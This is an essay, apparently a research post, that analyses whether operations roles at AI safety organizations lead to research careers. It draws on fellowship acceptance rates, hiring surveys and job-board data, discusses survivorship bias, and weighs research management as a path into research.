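Counting published failures as well wouldn't fix this, because successes are much more likely to become public. Organizations publish profiles of their researchers, but rarely of operations staff who tried to move into research and failed. Suppose 100 operations staff try to make the move and five succeed. Four of the five have profiles that mention their old jobs, while two of the other 95 write about giving up. A reader who found all six stories would calculate a success rate of 67%, when the real rate is 5%.

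This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a route only by the people who completed it. It affects the promotion stories too, because 80,000 Hours consulted people who were often already leaders and so was likely to hear about promotions. Anderljung and Hadshar attract attention as examples because they do research now. Someone who held the same kind of job and left the field would be much harder to find.

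The bias also makes it difficult to learn what causes success. Strong credentials are common among the people who moved into research, but this doesn't show that credentials help, because there may be plenty of lawyers and PhDs in operations who wanted to do research and never got the chance. Those who moved might also have reached research without the operations job, as Ó hÉigeartaigh probably would have if he had taken a postdoc.

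Accounts written before the outcome is known are less affected by survivorship bias. Jim first posted about his search in March 2025, when he was still looking. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) describes two volunteer projects that were still being finished, one of them a redesign of an events page for AISafety.com. If enough people wrote such accounts at the start, and someone checked on all of them three years later, the results would be more informative than another dozen profiles of directors. But people who give up have little reason to post an update.

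An applicant can do a small version of this check by asking an employer what happened to everyone who has held the job, including those who left. The sample may be tiny, but if, for example, two of three former operations associates never got into research, a complete answer has to include them.

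## What surveys and hiring data show

Nobody seems to have published a survey tracking how many operations staff become researchers. The 2017 survey behind 80,000 Hours' warning and later studies mostly cover hiring. Their findings still help show whether an operations job is easier to get than a place in research, and whether research employers want what operations staff have learned.

### The odds of getting into research

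Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of posts and documents about hiring in the field. That figure comes from the reviewer's own research, which was unpublished at the time. MATS, a well-known fellowship, is somewhat less selective. Its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, a rate of 5.7%.

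Among applicants who chose the policy and strategy track, 3.8% got an offer, compared with 6.4% for the empirical track, which covers experimental work. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the groups overlap, but these figures give no reason to think that policy is an easier way in for someone without a technical background.

Acceptance rates also depend on which applicants are counted. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. In 2022 it accepted a third of its applicants, so advice from someone who got in then may be badly out of date.

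People can apply to several programmes, so their chance of getting into at least one can be higher than a single programme's 3% acceptance rate, though a thin research record will hurt every application. About twenty research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in total in 2026. Their selection criteria differ, and reviewers with thousands of applications can't spend long on each, so some good candidates are probably rejected by chance.

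Fellows also have a fairly good idea of what comes next. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, which includes more than research. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found about the same retention among more than 600 fellowship alumni. It was a quick analysis that used AI tools to extract the data, relied on personal judgement about who counted as working in AI safety, and missed anyone who hadn't mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. There are no comparable figures, even rough ones, for operations staff.

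### Is an operations job easier to get?

Far fewer programmes train people for other kinds of work. About seven expected to take around 300 people in total in 2026, including those on fellowships for journalists, policy staff and founders. Someone who wants to run a hiring round or a fellowship will usually have to apply directly for a job.

These jobs can attract hundreds of applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organization received 670 applications for a single special projects post. The implied success rate of 0.15% is lower than that of MATS, partly because a vacancy has one place and a MATS cohort has over a hundred. Many of the applications also have no realistic chance. Recruiters described CVs tailored so closely to the advert that they couldn't be genuine, from people who couldn't discuss their own experience on a call.

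It would be more useful to know how many applicants could do the job. People who run talent programmes say that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies attract hundreds of people but only zero to five who meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, a good understanding of AI safety, and general competence. If five people qualify, each has perhaps a one in five chance. But a hiring manager interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* routinely found at least twenty candidates per round who looked ready to advance. With twenty, the chance falls to 5%, about the same as for the average MATS applicant.

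Both figures come from people's impressions of their own hiring rounds. They may also describe different stages of hiring, since a candidate who looks good on paper can do badly later. One organization found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly poorly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

The shortage seems to be worst in senior posts. 80,000 Hours cites two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, in which AI safety organizations said they struggled most to fill senior management and operations roles. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarizes 80,000 Hours' survey of 38 people running leading organizations. Respondents reported trouble finding good chiefs of staff and people with policy experience. Barnes doesn't say how many gave each answer, so the survey is better for suggesting which roles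 are hard to fill than for measuring the size of the shortage.

A rough count from summer 2026 suggests that the complaints are real. Over six months, organizations filled only seven of 27 senior operations vacancies. Many of the searches had lasted at least four months, and about half of the successful ones were closed rounds, which outsiders couldn't apply to.

### Why experienced people still get rejected

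A job can be hard to get even when the employer is short of people. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals and seven people on the hiring side. One senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, several interviews and a work trial. Seven of the 18 professionals no longer felt they could keep investing in the move into AI safety.

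Most of these applicants came forward after an earlier article about how hard it is to get in, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had found work from people who were still looking. Still, some of these applicants had no success, even though they are the kind of people employers say they can't find.

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* is a freelance web designer's account of spending six months treating paid work like a side project. The designer had some promising leads but no paid contract in the field. One commenter pointed out that people wouldn't need to do months of unpaid work if generalists were in huge demand, and suggested saying that the field needs "highly skilled generalists" instead. Ben West, a hiring manager, was sceptical of the common advice to write publicly. He thought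 applicants should show success in the work they want to be hired for, but admitted that this is especially hard in generalist roles.

Employers may be overlooking good candidates for senior operations jobs. Someone who spent the summer of 2026 matching people to these jobs had spoken to about 100 candidates, roughly 40 of whom had more than ten years' experience. Many knew AI safety well and were strongly committed to it. Employers tended to reject them either at the first stage or at the end, often for "cultural fit". The matchmaker suspected that inexperienced recruiters relied too much on the field's jargon. Someone else suggested that young founders say they want a senior person but aren't ready to give one real authority.

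That explanation is plausible, but it comes from someone who was trying to place these candidates, and few of the roughly 60 referrals had led to offers by then. Employers also see work tests and references that a matchmaker doesn't. Both sides largely agree that a personal connection is the most reliable way to get hired, so people who want an operations job partly to make connections may lack the ones that would help them get it.

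### Does it take weeks or months to learn the field?

People disagree about who is qualified largely because they disagree about how quickly newcomers can pick up context. An operations manager at a think tank that covers dozens of issues estimated that a really good programme manager needs two or three weeks. Several people involved in hiring have also said that a competent senior professional needs only weeks for most generalist roles. One organization hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and reported that the new hire learned enough within weeks and made the organization much more efficient.

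Barnes offers some support for this. Several of the 38 leaders thought that people who were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience could get enough context for jobs outside technical research from a fellowship or a BlueDot Impact course on the basics of AI safety.

Others think this is far too optimistic. Someone who runs AI safety talent programmes said it can take months to reach the level needed for core work, and that people often never reach it. Newcomers tend to start with the wrong idea of the field's priorities, and a programme manager in a small organization makes strategic decisions every week. The former head of a regional AI safety group doubted that anyone could reach that level in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who say so have low standards.

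They may be describing different jobs, since narrow roles need less context than strategic ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing how hires with and without prior context perform a year later.

People often learn the least about research in the jobs that need the least context. Some of these jobs are also rare. For example, finance was among the main skills in only 43 of the 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026.

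### Which skills carry over

80,000 Hours tags each posting with the main skills it requires, which gives a rough picture of which skills employers want in the same person. Research was a main skill in 43% of the postings. Operations was one in 19%, though the true figure may be nearer 15%, because 80,000 Hours counted strategy jobs as operations until mid-2024. Employers often wanted research combined with policy (11% of all postings) or software engineering (10%), but research with operations wasn't among the common combinations.

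Operations experience looks much more useful for reaching senior management. Among 349 postings for directors, heads, chiefs and similar roles, 52% required management and 36% operations, but only 9% required research. About a fifth required both management and operations, and others combined management with strategy or policy. This fits the careers described earlier, in which people rose from operations to run organizations without becoming researchers.

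The tags exaggerate the split somewhat because they record only the most important skills. The director of a research organization, for example, presumably needs to understand research even if the advert emphasizes management. The job board also omits closed hiring rounds, which are probably common for senior posts, and the adverts don't show what jobs the people hired had before.

A person's earlier profession may help them move into research more than their operations job does. Of the 44 postings that required legal skills, 25 also required research. A lawyer who spends two years running a nonprofit's operations might therefore do better to apply for research posts as a lawyer who knows AI safety than as an operations manager.

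In late 2025, MATS held 23 interviews about research hiring with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they wanted people who could work almost independently from the start. When judging candidates, they relied most on having worked with them directly or on a recommendation from someone whose judgement they trusted.

Operations staff whom researchers already trust could benefit from this. But research employers also want to know about a candidate's "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. Colleagues rarely see this ability in someone who runs the office. A beginner from operations would also need supervision, which organizations are short of.

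MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. They saw growing demand for "Amplifiers", MATS's term for people who help research along by managing projects or turning technical findings into action. This favors operations staff who want to stay close to research more than those who want to do it themselves. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, with fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. MATS also isn't a neutral observer, since it trains both researchers and research managers.

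For policy jobs, interviewees wanted people with experience inside government. Barnes reports that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty. An operations job at a safety nonprofit doesn't usually provide that experience, so someone committed to policy work might learn more from a junior job in a legislator's office.

### Is research management a nearer step?

Research management involves daily contact with research and is open to some people who have never done any. 80,000 Hours, drawing on a conversation with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, calls the role a "substantial bottleneck". It requires interpersonal skills, management experience and some familiarity with safety research, and many people with that familiarity would rather do research themselves. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs research fellowships, offered $5,000 to anyone who referred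 a successful candidate.

Views differ on how much research knowledge a research manager needs. 80,000 Hours says that research managers often don't need to be great researchers. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* treats AI safety knowledge as something people can learn, and ranks wanting to help others above wanting to do research. But in *Research Manager, AI Safety*, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative asks for experience in both technical research and governance and policy research.

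In an account of their job, MATS's research managers say they need domain knowledge and research experience to give useful feedback, and that they often have advanced technical degrees. But in its autumn 2026 advert for the job, MATS lists a PhD or similar research experience as desirable but not essential, and requires only familiarity with the basic ideas of AI safety. So applicants without a research background have a chance, but they may be competing with people who have that background.

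Research management has an advantage over most operations work as a path to research because it can give people co-authored papers to show employers. MATS says that some of its research managers have become co-authors on papers they supported. Being a middle author doesn't prove that someone can lead a study, but a research employer will probably find it more relevant than experience running conferences well.

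*Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, makes the strongest case for using research management to advance a research career. It recommends spending about three months as a contract research manager for five research groups. The manager would see how different mentors work and why projects fail, which might take over a year to learn by joining the projects one at a time. They would also meet five mentors and 15 to 20 junior researchers, some of whom could later recommend them for jobs.

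This advice is for people who already do research. The author says that anyone without a first-author paper should probably get one first, and that the manager's own research may lose momentum in the meantime. The post is openly meant to highlight overlooked advantages, and it doesn't fairly compare managing with doing research for those three months. It has no data on what happened to people who tried this. The author did go from managing six groups to a research fellowship, but was considering moving into research management permanently.

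Several other research managers have come from research. Of the three who describe their careers for MATS, one has a PhD in AI and had decided against a research career, one worked in plasma physics and then studied the history of technology, and one first joined MATS as a researcher. In its advert, MATS mentions advancement to leading a team of research managers and running major projects, but not to a research post.

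Research management may be worth doing anyway. MATS fellows estimated that it helped them get 18% more done on average. For a manager with six fellows, that adds up to about one extra fellow's work (108%). Daniel Filan, the research manager who makes this calculation, considers the numbers plausible but not obviously right, and people aren't very good at estimating how much they would have done without help. There is still no good evidence, though, that research management helps people become researchers.

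### The missing transition rate

None of these sources counts moves from operations to research. There isn't even a good recent estimate of how many people work in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says somebody should publish one that includes operations staff.

Someone could start by repeating the analysis in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* for operations staff. LinkedIn job histories would show who had moved from an operations post to a research post. They wouldn't show who had wanted to move, and counting only those people could greatly change the estimated success rate.

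Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI safety organizations employed 300 operations staff five years ago and that 10 of them now do research, a rate of about 3%. Most of the 300 may have been happy in operations. If only 60 wanted to do research, and all 10 came from that group, the rate among those 60 is about 17%. The 3% figure would help an organization estimate how many of its operations staff will leave for research, but the 17% figure is more relevant to an applicant who wants to become a researcher.

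Perhaps only 25 of the 60 ever applied for a research post, in which case 40% of applicants succeeded. That figure would overstate a newcomer's chances, because the other 35 also started out hoping to move into research.

Even with the 17% figure, an applicant couldn't tell whether the operations job had helped without knowing what happened to similar people who never took one. If 15 out of 60 such people got into research by applying to fellowships and working on projects in their spare time, their rate would be 25%, and the operations job would look like the less effective route.
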